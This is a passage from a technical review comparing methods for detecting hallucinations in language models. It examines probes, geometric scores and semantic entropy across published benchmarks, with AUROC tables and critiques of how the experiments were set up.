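Almost every AUROC in these papers also comes from answers within a single dataset or subject area. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2026) found in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* that many geometric scores are sensitive to changes in task domain, and that different scores capture different kinds of hallucination. A simple normalisation to offset the domain changes raised AUROC by 34 points in tests on mixed domains. A score can therefore rank answers well within mathematics and within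 history but badly when the two are mixed, as they would be in ordinary use.

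## Comparisons published by the inventors of supervised probes

Papers that introduce a supervised probe contain some of the missing comparisons. The inventors train the probe on hundreds or thousands of labelled answers and often use training-free scores or sampling as baselines. These comparisons favour the probe because its training and test answers come from the same dataset.

### Semantic entropy, entropy probes and correctness probes

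Kossen and colleagues' semantic entropy probe could lose accuracy because it estimates semantic entropy from a single pass and because it is trained without right-or-wrong labels. In *ICR Probe*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared it with full semantic entropy, SAPLMA and their own new probe. They drew 10,000 examples from each of four datasets, trained on 80 per cent and tested on the rest, and took the labels from the datasets' annotations. HotpotQA's questions require combining several facts, and HaluEval was made for testing hallucination detectors. The table averages their results over Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

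| Detector | HaluEval | SQuAD | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Score | 0.539 | 0.561 | 0.551 | 0.560 |
| Perplexity | 0.564 | 0.571 | 0.668 | 0.725 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.711 | 0.644 | 0.687 | 0.669 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.763 | 0.719 | 0.738 | 0.756 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.680 | 0.666 | 0.646 | 0.749 |
| SAPLMA | 0.771 | 0.707 | 0.788 | 0.788 |
| ICR Probe | 0.801 | 0.774 | 0.810 | 0.767 |

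Full semantic entropy outperforms the probe that approximates it in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by 5.9 points on average. Part of this gap may come from which tokens the probe uses. Zhang and colleagues describe their entropy probe as working on tokens before generation, so it would have no access to the answer.

SAPLMA's small lead over semantic entropy is more surprising, because SAPLMA was trained on thousands of labelled answers from the same dataset on which it was tested. It leads by only 2.0 points on average and loses in four of the 12 combinations. The ICR Probe beats semantic entropy in all 12, by 1.0 to 9.4 points, with the narrowest leads on TriviaQA. The Attention Score, which led the other detectors on the FAVA passages, does worse than perplexity on average here.

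### The same signal with and without labels

A probe and a training-free score usually differ in both their inputs and their use of labels, so either or both could explain a gap in performance. The ICR Probe allows a closer comparison because Zhang and colleagues also tested the raw score they built it from.

The ICR Score measures whether a layer's update to a token's hidden state comes mainly from attention or from the feed-forward block. Zhang and colleagues take the 20 earlier tokens with the highest attention weights and compute how far the update points towards each token's hidden state. They convert these values into proportions and compare them with the attention weights using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for non-overlapping ones. If attention puts weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on two tokens and the update splits evenly between them, the divergence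 is 0.15. A low score suggests the update mostly carries information from the context, and a high one suggests the feed-forward block contributed more.

The raw score averages this number over the answer's tokens at a single layer. The ICR Probe feeds the averages from all layers into a small neural network. Zhang and colleagues report the raw score on HaluEval for Qwen2.5. They don't name the dataset for the other two models. The table is based on the assumption that it was also HaluEval.

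| Detector on HaluEval | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Score | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.568 |
| Raw ICR Score, best layer | 0.769 | 0.745 | 0.731 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.759 | 0.746 | 0.785 |
| SAPLMA | 0.780 | 0.724 | 0.810 |
| ICR Probe | 0.800 | 0.760 | 0.844 |

Training adds 3.1 points with Qwen, 1.5 with Llama and 11.2 with Gemma. These gains come from both the labels and the probe's access to every layer. An untrained average over the layers would separate the two effects, but Zhang and colleagues don't report one. The raw score also uses labels to choose the best layer, which is layer 11 for Qwen, 10 for Llama and 21 for Gemma.

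For two of the three models, the raw score, a single number from one layer, did about as well as semantic entropy and either beat SAPLMA or came within two points of it. Zhang and colleagues leave this score out of their main comparison, where the Attention Score is the only training-free score computed from the model's internal activations. Someone who read only that table would conclude that such scores perform much worse than probes.

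Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, found a much larger effect of labels. They treat each attention map as a graph, with tokens as nodes and attention weights as links. Every layer has many attention heads, each with its own map A, and for each head they form the graph's Laplacian, L = D − A. The diagonal matrix D holds the average attention that each token receives from itself and all later tokens. Because L is triangular, its eigenvalues are simply its diagonal entries:

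λᵢ = average attention received by token i − attention from token i to itself

If a token has a weight of 0.5 on itself and receives 0.2 and 0.1 from the two tokens after it, the average of the three weights is 0.267, and subtracting 0.5 gives an eigenvalue of −0.233. The Attention Score uses only the logarithm of the token's weight on itself. The new detector, LapEigvals, takes the k largest eigenvalues from every head, compresses them to 512 numbers and fits a logistic regression to them.

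Binkowski and colleagues compared their supervised probe, a logistic regression, with two versions of the Attention Score. The original version sums the log-determinants over attention heads, while the trained version gives each head's log-determinant to the same kind of logistic regression. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge the answers.

| Model | Detector | CoQA | HaluEval | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
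|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attention Score | 0.493 | 0.589 | 0.556 | 0.538 | 0.532 | 0.541 |
| | Trained log-determinants | 0.769 | 0.827 | 0.793 | 0.748 | 0.842 | 0.814 |
| | LapEigvals | 0.830 | 0.874 | 0.827 | 0.791 | 0.889 | 0.829 |
| | LapEigvals' lead over Attention Score, in points | 33.7 | 28.5 | 27.1 | 25.3 | 35.7 | 28.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Attention Score | 0.509 | 0.588 | 0.546 | 0.530 | 0.515 | 0.581 |
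| | Trained log-determinants | 0.700 | 0.801 | 0.690 | 0.734 | 0.789 | 0.795 |
| | LapEigvals | 0.812 | 0.828 | 0.693 | 0.757 | 0.832 | 0.787 |
| | LapEigvals' lead over Attention Score, in points | 30.3 | 24.0 | 14.7 | 22.7 | 31.7 | 20.6 |
| Phi-3.5 | Attention Score | 0.520 | 0.541 | 0.594 | 0.504 | 0.540 | 0.554 |
| | Trained log-determinants | 0.745 | 0.818 | 0.815 | 0.769 | 0.848 | 0.755 |
| | LapEigvals | 0.821 | 0.836 | 0.826 | 0.795 | 0.872 | 0.777 |
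| | LapEigvals' lead over Attention Score, in points | 30.1 | 29.5 | 23.2 | 29.1 | 33.2 | 22.3 |

LapEigvals outperforms the Attention Score by 27.3 points on average. Training on the log-determinants accounts for 23.8 of those points, and switching to Laplacian eigenvalues adds the other 3.5. Most of the gap therefore comes from fitting weights to individual heads rather than from the new feature.

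The untrained score may perform poorly because it sums the log-determinants across heads. If wrong answers have higher log-determinants in some heads and lower ones in others, the differences cancel in the sum, whereas a classifier can weight those heads with opposite signs. The results on TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B fit this explanation, since right and wrong answers differed significantly in 80 per cent of the heads, yet the summed score reached only 0.532. With thousands of answers, though, even slight differences are statistically significant.

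### Spread across layers

*Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced SIVR, a probe built on a more direct measure of spread. SIVR takes one token's hidden states at all layers and computes two statistics. The first is the log-determinant of their covariance, the same kind of volume as in EigenScore but taken over layers instead of sampled answers. The second is circular variance, which ignores the length of the hidden states. It scales each one to length one, averages them and subtracts the length of the average from one. The result is 0 for two vectors that point the same way and 0.13 for two at an angle of 60 degrees.

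SIVR adds the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities and a compressed copy of the hidden states. A small transformer trained on labelled answers processes these features token by token. The closest training-free alternatives are the Chain-of-Embedding scores, CoE-R and CoE-C, which also follow a hidden state through the layers.

The test covered seven question-answering datasets and five sets of statements that the model had to classify as true or false. Srey and colleagues judged TriviaQA and SciQ (science questions) with a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.7 and used exact matching for closed answers such as multiple choice. The averages over all 12 datasets are:

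| Model | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | CoE-R | CoE-C | SAPLMA | SIVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.676 | 0.689 | 0.542 | 0.613 | 0.747 | 0.795 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.670 | 0.692 | 0.472 | 0.572 | 0.767 | 0.809 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.677 | 0.642 | 0.508 | 0.585 | 0.720 | 0.754 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 0.723 | 0.604 | 0.564 | 0.577 | 0.772 | 0.806 |

Sampling compares better on some tasks than it does in these averages. With Llama-3.2-3B, semantic entropy reaches 0.844 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.779 for SAPLMA and 0.893 for SIVR. On medical multiple-choice questions, it scores about the same as SIVR (0.669 and 0.666), but on the MATH dataset it scores 0.673 and SIVR 0.835. Most of the datasets have only about 200 test answers, so a single AUROC has a standard error of about three points, and the averages are more reliable. Semantic entropy's low figure for Qwen-3-14B is odd because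 it is 12 points below that of plain token entropy.

On some datasets, CoE-R does poorly because it ranks answers in the wrong direction. On SciQ its AUROC is 0.654 with Llama-3.2-3B but 0.323 with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.272 with Qwen-3-4B. Reversing the ranking would turn 0.272 into 0.728, so the score still carries information about correctness. The formula fixes in advance which pattern indicates a correct answer, but that pattern changes even between two models of the same family. Srey and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the lengths and angles behind the CoE scores and got consistently higher AUROCs, as one would expect if the labels supply the missing direction.

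Srey and colleagues also trained their classifier on the log-determinant and circular variance alone. It averaged 0.771 with Llama-3.2-3B, 0.740 with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.713 with Ministral-8B, compared with 0.781, 0.788 and 0.755 when trained on full hidden states. Two measures of spread per token therefore retain much of what a probe can extract from thousands of coordinates, at least when the classifier learns from labels how to use them. Without any training, both measures did better than the CoE scores on average, but they were not tested against EigenScore or the Hidden Score.

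### A shift of the mean

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, argue that wrong answers differ from right ones in where their hidden states lie, rather than in how widely those states scatter. They used prewritten responses labelled factual or hallucinated from TruthfulQA and two dialogue datasets, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial. They fed these to Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B and took the hidden state of the last token.

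The mean shift δ = μ₁ − μ₀ is the average hidden state of the hallucinated responses minus that of the factual ones. Lee and colleagues trained logistic regressions on different parts of the hidden states to find out how much of the signal lies along δ. The figures are averages over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

| Input to the logistic regression | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full hidden state, with a penalty on large weights | 0.952 |
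| Full hidden state, no penalty | 0.928 |
| Position along δ only | 0.834 |
| Position along δ and four other directions | 0.891 |
| Everything except the position along δ | 0.499 |

One direction out of about 4,000 gives 78 per cent of the unpenalised probe's advantage over chance. The remaining directions can help even if the two groups differ only in their means. Random variation along δ is correlated with variation in other directions, so a classifier can use those directions to subtract part of the variation along δ. Shrinkage linear discriminant analysis does this using the means and one covariance matrix shared by both groups. It reaches 0.920, closing 73 per cent of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952.

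The drop to 0.499 follows from algebra, although it looks like the strongest evidence in the table. Removing δ gives the two groups the same mean, so the best weights for a logistic regression are all zero, however much the groups differ in spread.

Lee and colleagues also report that the largest eigenvalues of the two groups' covariance matrices correlate at 0.96 or above. This doesn't show that the groups have equal spread either, because doubling every eigenvalue of one group would leave the correlation unchanged. A comparison with a neural network is more persuasive, because the network can use differences in spread as well as position, yet its AUROC stayed within 0.002 of the penalised logistic regression's in all nine combinations.

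One can infer that a mean shift leaves scores such as EigenScore unchanged, although Lee and colleagues do not work this out. Adding the same vector δ to every hidden state in a group also moves the group's average by δ, so the distances from the average stay the same. Suppose two sampled answers to one question lie at 1 and 3 along some direction, and two answers to another question lie at 5 and 7. Both pairs have a variance of 1, so a score that measures only spread gives them the same value, while a probe with its threshold at 4 separates them.

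EigenScore and the Hidden Score do not subtract the average hidden state, so they measure more than spread. A shift can affect them by changing the lengths of the hidden states and the angles between them. The effect is probably small, because the direction δ accounts for less than 3 per cent of the total variance. A shift could also affect SIVR's measures if it is strong in the middle layers and weak in the early ones, because it would then change the distances between a token's hidden states at different layers.

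The experiment also does not show whether scatter among sampled answers is informative, because each example has a single prewritten response. INSIDE, one of the baselines, has an average AUROC of 0.565, but Lee and colleagues gave every method the same stored hidden states, which include no sampled answers to compare. LLM-Check scores exactly 0.500 on all three datasets. A detector scores 0.500 when it assigns every response the same value, so the adapted version was probably not working.

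The direction δ from prewritten TruthfulQA responses does not seem to transfer directly to answers that a model writes itself. In a pilot test, Lee and colleagues applied it to 817 answers generated by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and got an AUROC of 0.477. The mean shift computed from the generated answers was almost perpendicular to the original one. Generated answers may still have a mean shift of their own, but the pilot results don't include a measure of how well it separates right answers from wrong ones.

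### Tuning of the baselines

The experiments by Lee and colleagues also show that probes benefit from careful tuning. In their main comparison, a logistic probe averaged 0.918 on the last layer, 0.941 on the middle layer and 0.952 on the best layer. On instruction-tuned versions of the models, a stronger penalty on large weights raised the best-layer probe's score from 0.935 to 0.957.

The new probes beat older ones by similar margins. The ICR Probe beats SAPLMA by 2.5 points on average, and SIVR beats it by 3.4 to 4.8 points in the four models in the table above. Srey and colleagues trained SAPLMA on the hidden state of the last token, whereas their own method combines all tokens and layers. Choosing a better layer and using a stronger penalty might remove much of such a lead.

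Zhang and colleagues say that every baseline had the same experimental setup, but they report a search over settings only for their own method. With Gemma-2 on TriviaQA, the ICR Probe scored 0.641 with one hidden layer and 0.800 with four. SAPLMA scored 0.775, so the ranking of the two methods depended on the number of layers. Zhang and colleagues also compared four values for the number of attended tokens, and the figures for the chosen value, 20, are identical to those in the main results. This suggests that they selected it on the test answers. Using 20 tokens scored 0.8 to 2.9 points higher than using all tokens.

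Binkowski and colleagues likewise tried five values of k and kept the best result. Their lead on TriviaQA doesn't depend on this selection, since LapEigvals with k = 5 beat untransformed attention eigenvalues with k = 100.

The choice of layer is the main uncertainty for the training-free baselines, since the Attention Score's accuracy depends heavily on it. Binkowski and colleagues appear to combine all layers in their main table, and Zhang and colleagues don't say which layer they used, so some of the deficit may come from the setup. But in most cases a better layer would have to add more than 20 points to match LapEigvals, and no reported effect of tuning the probes' layer or penalty is nearly that large.

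Probes also score lower when they are used as baselines. The ICR Probe scored between 0.733 and 0.844 in its inventors' tests. It averages 0.578 in the main comparison by Lee and colleagues, and an adaptation in another of their tables reaches 0.798. That adaptation uses simpler ratios and similarities between layers instead of the comparison with attention weights. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they ran the method outside the setting its inventors designed it for.

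## Independent benchmarks on question answering, reasoning and code

Researchers who introduced geometric scores barely tested them against semantic entropy or well-trained probes, and those who introduced probes rarely gave EigenScore the sampled answers it needs. A benchmark that runs every detector on the same answers can provide the missing comparisons. In the broadest one described here, by Li and colleagues, supervised probes lead by a wide margin. Their lead over EigenScore and semantic entropy depends partly on how the benchmark ran those two methods. In a second study with a different setup, semantic entropy outperformed a probe.

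### One set of answers for every detector

Li and colleagues ran 16 detectors on answers from Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B across 17 datasets. Eight of these test question answering. ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA are multiple choice, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA contain open questions, and SQuAD, HotpotQA, CoQA and HaluEval-QA supply a text to answer from. Seven more cover school mathematics (GSM8K and SVAMP), applying scientific or mathematical theorems (TheoremQA), short Python programs (HumanEval and MBPP), multilingual reading comprehension (Belebele) and tool use (xLAM), where the model has to pick a software tool and write the exact call. The last two cover summarization and answers based on retrieved documents.

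Every detector scores the same answers and is evaluated against the same GPT-4o-mini labels, and all the sampling methods use the same five samples per question. The trained detectors use 60 per cent of each dataset for training, and all detectors are tested on a separate 20 per cent. Differences in AUROC therefore can't come from different answers or labels, but the trained detectors have the advantage of training on examples from the same dataset as the test examples.

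The table shows averages over all 17 datasets. In self-evaluation, the model is asked whether its own answer is correct. The SelfCheckGPT row is for the version that compares sentences by BERTScore, which measures similarity using word embeddings. MIND is a neural network trained on labelled answers. The benchmark lists the logistic probe as a semantic entropy probe, but it is trained on correctness labels.

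| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.651 | 0.623 | 0.609 | 0.613 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.621 | 0.603 | 0.588 | 0.584 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.692 | 0.653 | 0.609 | 0.627 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.693 | 0.719 | 0.593 | 0.604 |
| Perplexity | 0.664 | 0.732 | 0.648 | 0.686 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.672 | 0.697 | 0.718 | 0.706 |
| Logistic probe | 0.635 | 0.778 | 0.622 | 0.692 |
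| SAPLMA | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.757 | 0.733 |
| MIND | 0.755 | 0.757 | 0.742 | 0.757 |

SAPLMA beats EigenScore by 9 to 16 points. EigenScore beats semantic entropy by 2 to 3 points on every model, but both do worse than perplexity, which needs no extra samples.

The probes' lead over label-free methods narrows to 4 to 6 points when only the best detector of each kind is compared. However, the best label-free method differs between models, so someone would need labelled answers to know which to choose. It is SelfCheckGPT for the smaller Llama model, perplexity for the larger one and self-evaluation for both Qwen models.

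Training on labels doesn't guarantee good detection either. The logistic probe nearly matches SAPLMA on Llama-3.1-8B but trails it by 11 points on Llama-3.2-3B and by 13 on Qwen3-8B. The ICR Probe, which beat SAPLMA in the paper that introduced it, averages between 0.587 and 0.611 here, below perplexity on all four models.

Li and colleagues conclude, partly from the average score of each family of methods, that access to a model's internals does not guarantee better detection. On Llama-3.2-3B, the methods that use internals average 0.659, and those that use only probabilities average 0.665. But the first group includes EigenScore and CCS as well as supervised probes, so its average is little evidence of how useful hidden states are to a well-trained classifier.

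### Where EigenScore matches a probe

The next table gives EigenScore's AUROC first and SAPLMA's second in each cell.

| Task | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.645 / 0.760 | 0.620 / 0.810 | 0.594 / 0.809 | 0.598 / 0.740 |
| Mathematics | 0.665 / 0.765 | 0.721 / 0.833 | 0.689 / 0.755 | 0.820 / 0.772 |
| Science | 0.625 / 0.786 | 0.513 / 0.699 | 0.689 / 0.765 | 0.660 / 0.723 |
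| Code | 0.774 / 0.732 | 0.721 / 0.712 | 0.629 / 0.601 | 0.537 / 0.616 |
| Tool use | 0.654 / 0.858 | 0.622 / 0.932 | 0.606 / 0.898 | 0.682 / 0.880 |
| Multilingual reading | 0.667 / 0.680 | 0.530 / 0.682 | 0.563 / 0.635 | 0.545 / 0.749 |

EigenScore wins in four cells of the table, three of them on code. It loses every comparison on summarization and retrieved documents, which are not shown in the table. The largest gaps are on tool use, where SAPLMA leads by 20 to 31 points.

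The code results rest partly on HumanEval, which has only 33 test answers. On Llama-3.2-3B, SAPLMA's HumanEval AUROC of 0.778 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.561 to 0.944. SAPLMA also had fewer than 100 training answers from the dataset's 164 problems. EigenScore's lead over SAPLMA with Qwen3-8B comes entirely from HumanEval (0.731 against 0.636), and SAPLMA is ahead on MBPP.

EigenScore's two wins on Llama models are more interesting because they come from MBPP, where it leads 0.778 to 0.686 on the 3B model and 0.747 to 0.612 on the 8B model. On the 3B model it also beats the other methods that use the same samples, the best of which, lexical similarity, scores 0.712. On the 8B model, SelfCheckGPT ties with it at 0.747. Variation among sampled programs may therefore help detect errors from these two models. The labels are a weak point, though, because GPT-4o-mini assigns them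 by comparing the code with a reference solution, and a correct program can look very different from the reference.

EigenScore's win on mathematics with Qwen3-14B is less reliable. Almost every SVAMP result for this model is a multiple of 1/675, as expected if only five of the 140 test answers were wrong (5 × 135 = 675). At that error rate, the probes would have had about 15 wrong answers to train on. EigenScore reaches 0.963 on SVAMP and SAPLMA 0.942, but that gap is far too small to be meaningful with five wrong answers. On GSM8K, EigenScore leads by 0.677 to 0.601, mostly because SAPLMA does so badly, when it scores at least 0.814 there with each of the other three models. Lexical similarity also averages slightly higher than EigenScore across the two mathematics datasets (0.824 against 0.820), so the result favours sampling in general more than geometry.

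### How EigenScore was run

EigenScore had several disadvantages in this benchmark. It used five samples and last-layer embeddings, but the default configuration stores only a window of middle layers, so the last layer available may not have been the model's final one. Li and colleagues also do not mention feature clipping. Clipping changes how the model generates, so it could not have been applied to EigenScore alone when all the sampling methods shared one set of samples.

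The multiple-choice results suggest that these embeddings lose information. On CommonsenseQA, EigenScore is at chance for both Llama models (0.502 and 0.509), while lexical similarity scores 0.664 and 0.684 on the same samples. The samples evidently disagreed more often when the model was wrong, but the embeddings of these very short answers did not reflect that disagreement.

EigenScore also loses its lead on CoQA and SQuAD, where it did best in Chen and colleagues' tests. In this benchmark, lexical similarity wins in six of the eight comparisons on those datasets. Newer models, longer answers, fewer samples or a worse layer could each explain the change, but the benchmark doesn't vary them separately.

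The benchmark independently tests only one geometric formula, EigenScore, in a modified form. Its 16 detectors do not include the Hidden Score, the Chain-of-Embedding scores, NCI or fDBD. We could not infer how single-pass geometric scores would perform from EigenScore's results under any setting.

A few other results look unreliable. HaloScope has identical AUROCs for the two Llama models on nine of the 17 datasets, although the models generated different answers, so some of these figures may have been copied or computed from the wrong files. Length-normalised entropy, which should use the five samples, has the same AUROC as perplexity on 13 datasets with Qwen3-8B. When the samples' likelihoods are missing, the code uses the single answer's token probabilities instead, which would produce this match.

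### Score direction and small test sets

Li and colleagues fix the direction of each score on the test set, separately for every detector and dataset, reversing the ranking if high scores go with correct answers. As a result, none of the AUROCs they report is below 0.5, even for detectors that barely work. These AUROCs measure how well a score separates right from wrong answers when someone already knows which end of the scale means "wrong".

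That knowledge is a form of supervision. Under this rule, CoE-R's reversed rankings on science questions in Srey and colleagues' tests would have counted as successes. The rule matters less for a supervised probe because the probe has already learned a direction from its training answers.

Reversing scores also raises the results of useless detectors. If m wrong and n right answers receive random scores, the AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

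√((m + n + 1) / (12mn))

The HumanEval results for Llama-3.2-3B are consistent with a test set of ten correct and 23 incorrect answers, or the reverse. On a set that small, a random detector's AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.11. If every AUROC below 0.5 is subtracted from 1, a random detector averages about 0.59 instead of 0.50. On TriviaQA, with 1,964 test answers, it would average only about 0.51. The HotpotQA results for Qwen3-8B seem to be affected even more. They are all consistent with a test set that has only 64 possible pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, such as eight of each, and a random detector would then average about 0.62.

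*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares uncertainty methods on TriviaQA, GSM8K and HumanEval, using unit tests to judge the code. The 16 methods tested on answers given without written-out reasoning included semantic entropy and perplexity but neither EigenScore nor a probe on hidden states. The paper does not reverse the direction of any score, and several AUROCs fall below 0.5. On TriviaQA with Qwen3-1.7B, the eccentricity score has an AUROC of 0.366, which would become 0.634 under Li and colleagues' rule. On GSM8K with the same model, semantic entropy scores 0.459 and perplexity 0.387, but these estimates are noisy because nearly all of the model's answers were wrong.

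Deg and EigV had the best average ranks in this setting. Both scores treat sampled answers as points in a network and measure how closely they are linked. Ou and colleagues averaged the ranks over seven metrics, some of which assess calibration rather than how well a score ranks answers. The order of the methods can differ on AUROC alone. With Qwen3-1.7B on TriviaQA, Deg and EigV both reach 0.699, the same as semantic entropy and slightly below perplexity's 0.710.

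### Model families and sizes

Methods that compare samples work better with the Llama models than with Qwen3. SelfCheckGPT averages 0.693 and 0.719 on the two Llama models but only 0.593 and 0.604 on the Qwen models, while lexical similarity drops less. Self-evaluation, by contrast, does better with Qwen3. Ou and colleagues found the same with smaller models from these families, where their version of self-evaluation performed about 12 per cent better on Qwen3 than on Llama 3.2. SAPLMA and MIND vary less, and neither family has a clear advantage.

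Li and colleagues also tested Llama-3.3-70B on seven datasets, five for question answering and two for code. Averages over the same datasets allow a comparison of three Llama sizes, although the models come from slightly different releases.

| Detector | 3B | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.693 | 0.670 | 0.631 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.647 | 0.635 | 0.620 |
| Perplexity | 0.673 | 0.739 | 0.718 |
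| SAPLMA | 0.766 | 0.809 | 0.757 |
| MIND | 0.764 | 0.763 | 0.796 |

EigenScore's decline with model size comes entirely from code, where it falls from 0.774 to 0.721 and then to 0.547. On the five question-answering datasets it stays between 0.649 and 0.665. Its advantage on code with the smaller Llama models therefore disappears at 70B, as it does with Qwen3-14B. This might be because larger models produce more varied correct programs, but small test sets could also explain part of the change.

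Model size has no consistent effect on the probes' performance. SAPLMA does best with the 8B model and MIND with the 70B model. Going from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-14B lowers SAPLMA's overall average by 2 points and raises MIND's by 1.5. These results give no reason to expect larger models to close the gap between probes and geometric scores, though 70B is still small compared with the leading commercial models.

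### Semantic entropy against a correctness probe

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested semantic entropy under more favourable conditions. It drew 1,000 questions from each of three datasets: TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions rewritten without answer choices). Each model gave one answer per question at low temperature, and another language model judged that answer. The model also gave ten answers at temperature 1, which were used to compute semantic entropy.

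They compared it with a semantic entropy probe and with a logistic probe trained on correctness labels. Both probes use the hidden state of the last prompt token. A fourth detector combines semantic entropy with the correctness probe in a second logistic regression.

| Model | Detector | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Semantic entropy | 0.884 | 0.737 | 0.688 |
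| | Entropy probe | 0.723 | 0.697 | 0.626 |
| | Correctness probe | 0.813 | 0.669 | 0.642 |
| | Combination | 0.863 | 0.702 | 0.666 |
| Qwen3-4B | Semantic entropy | 0.844 | 0.717 | 0.648 |
| | Entropy probe | 0.779 | 0.622 | 0.643 |
| | Correctness probe | 0.888 | 0.709 | 0.671 |
| | Combination | 0.910 | 0.722 | 0.681 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Semantic entropy | 0.752 | 0.777 | 0.701 |
| | Entropy probe | 0.748 | 0.776 | 0.634 |
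| | Correctness probe | 0.752 | 0.746 | 0.755 |
| | Combination | 0.785 | 0.761 | 0.789 |
| Ministral-8B | Semantic entropy | 0.823 | 0.811 | 0.772 |
| | Entropy probe | 0.729 | 0.798 | 0.539 |
| | Correctness probe | 0.750 | 0.759 | 0.569 |
| | Combination | 0.796 | 0.791 | 0.628 |

Semantic entropy outperforms the correctness probe in eight of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, does worse in three and ties in one. With about 150 test questions per dataset, most AUROCs have a standard error of three to six points, so many of these differences could be due to chance. But the choice of model clearly matters, since semantic entropy does better on all three datasets with Llama and Ministral but on only one with Qwen and one with Gemma.

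The two probes take the same type of input but are trained on different labels, so comparing them shows the effect of the labels. The probe trained on correctness labels beats the entropy probe in nine of the 12 combinations, and the three exceptions are all on BioASQ. Full semantic entropy beats the entropy probe in all 12, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' tests, though in one case by only a tenth of a point.

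Adding semantic entropy to the correctness probe raises AUROC in all 12 combinations, but adding the probe to semantic entropy raises it in only five and, on average, lowers it slightly on BioASQ and MedicalQA. The probe does consistently raise the average AUROC of the two entropy-based scores that take less compute, the entropy probe and the average negative log-probability of the answer. Phillips and colleagues describe adding the probe as a consistent improvement on the entropy-based scores, without excepting semantic entropy.

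The second logistic regression learned from the probe's predictions on the same questions used to train the probe. A probe looks more accurate on those questions than on new ones, so the combination could give it too much weight and do worse than one of the two signals alone. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge this problem but consider it mild. Fitting the combination on held-out predictions would show whether the two signals complement each other.

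### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies share one model, Llama-3.2-3B, and one dataset, TriviaQA, on which they rank semantic entropy and supervised probes in opposite orders. Phillips and colleagues report 0.884 for semantic entropy and 0.813 for the correctness probe. Li and colleagues report 0.791 for semantic entropy and 0.827 for the SAPLMA probe. Most of the reversal comes from semantic entropy, which differs by 9.3 points between the studies, while the probes differ by 1.4.

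| | Phillips and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Samples for semantic entropy | 10 | 5 |
| Weight of each sample | equal | based on its likelihood |
| Entailment model | DeBERTa | RoBERTa |
| Probe | logistic regression | neural network |
| Probe's input | last prompt token | hidden states averaged over the answer |
| Training answers | 700 | about 5,900 |
| Test answers | 150 | 1,964 |

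The probe in the first study had fewer training answers and no access to the answer it was judging. It could learn which questions the model tends to get wrong, but not whether a particular answer looked wrong. It is therefore surprising that its performance came so close to SAPLMA's. Much of what a probe learns on TriviaQA may be how difficult the question is, which could explain the result.

The number of samples affects how finely semantic entropy can rank questions. With equal weights, five samples allow only seven different values, and ten allow about 40. Li and colleagues' weights break many of the resulting ties, but they can hide disagreement.

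If two samples disagree and have log-likelihoods of −20 and −25, weighting them by likelihood gives weights of 0.993 and 0.007 and an entropy of 0.04. With equal weights, the entropy would be 0.69. Log-likelihood differences of this size are common when the values are summed over many tokens, but not when they are averaged per token. Li and colleagues call their values "sequence-level" without saying whether they summed or averaged them.

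Sampling-based detection could have done better in the benchmark, even with the same five samples. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.2-3B, lexical similarity reaches 0.825, almost matching SAPLMA. A version of SelfCheckGPT that uses the same RoBERTa entailment model as semantic entropy reaches 0.845, which is higher than SAPLMA. The number of samples and the entailment model therefore can't fully explain semantic entropy's poor result. How it groups and weights the samples is a more likely cause.

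The mathematics results show the same pattern. Semantic entropy scores between 0.509 and 0.616 on the two mathematics datasets, and lexical similarity between 0.688 and 0.824 on the same samples. If the log-likelihoods are sums, long derivations would make the weights even more unequal. The mutual-implication test could also lower semantic entropy's scores by separating correct derivations from one another.

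With Llama-3.1-8B, the gap on TriviaQA is larger still. The entailment version of SelfCheckGPT reaches 0.920, slightly above SAPLMA's 0.917, while semantic entropy reaches 0.709 and EigenScore 0.730. SelfCheckGPT scores the given answer, which semantic entropy and EigenScore do not, so only it can detect when that answer differs from samples that mostly agree. Comparing probes only with semantic entropy or EigenScore can therefore understate how well sampling-based methods detect hallucinations.

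Chance could also account for some of the reversal. The bootstrap standard deviations in Phillips and colleagues' test are 2.7 points for semantic entropy and 3.5 for the probe, so a true lead much smaller than 7.1 points is plausible.

### Answering only when the risk is low

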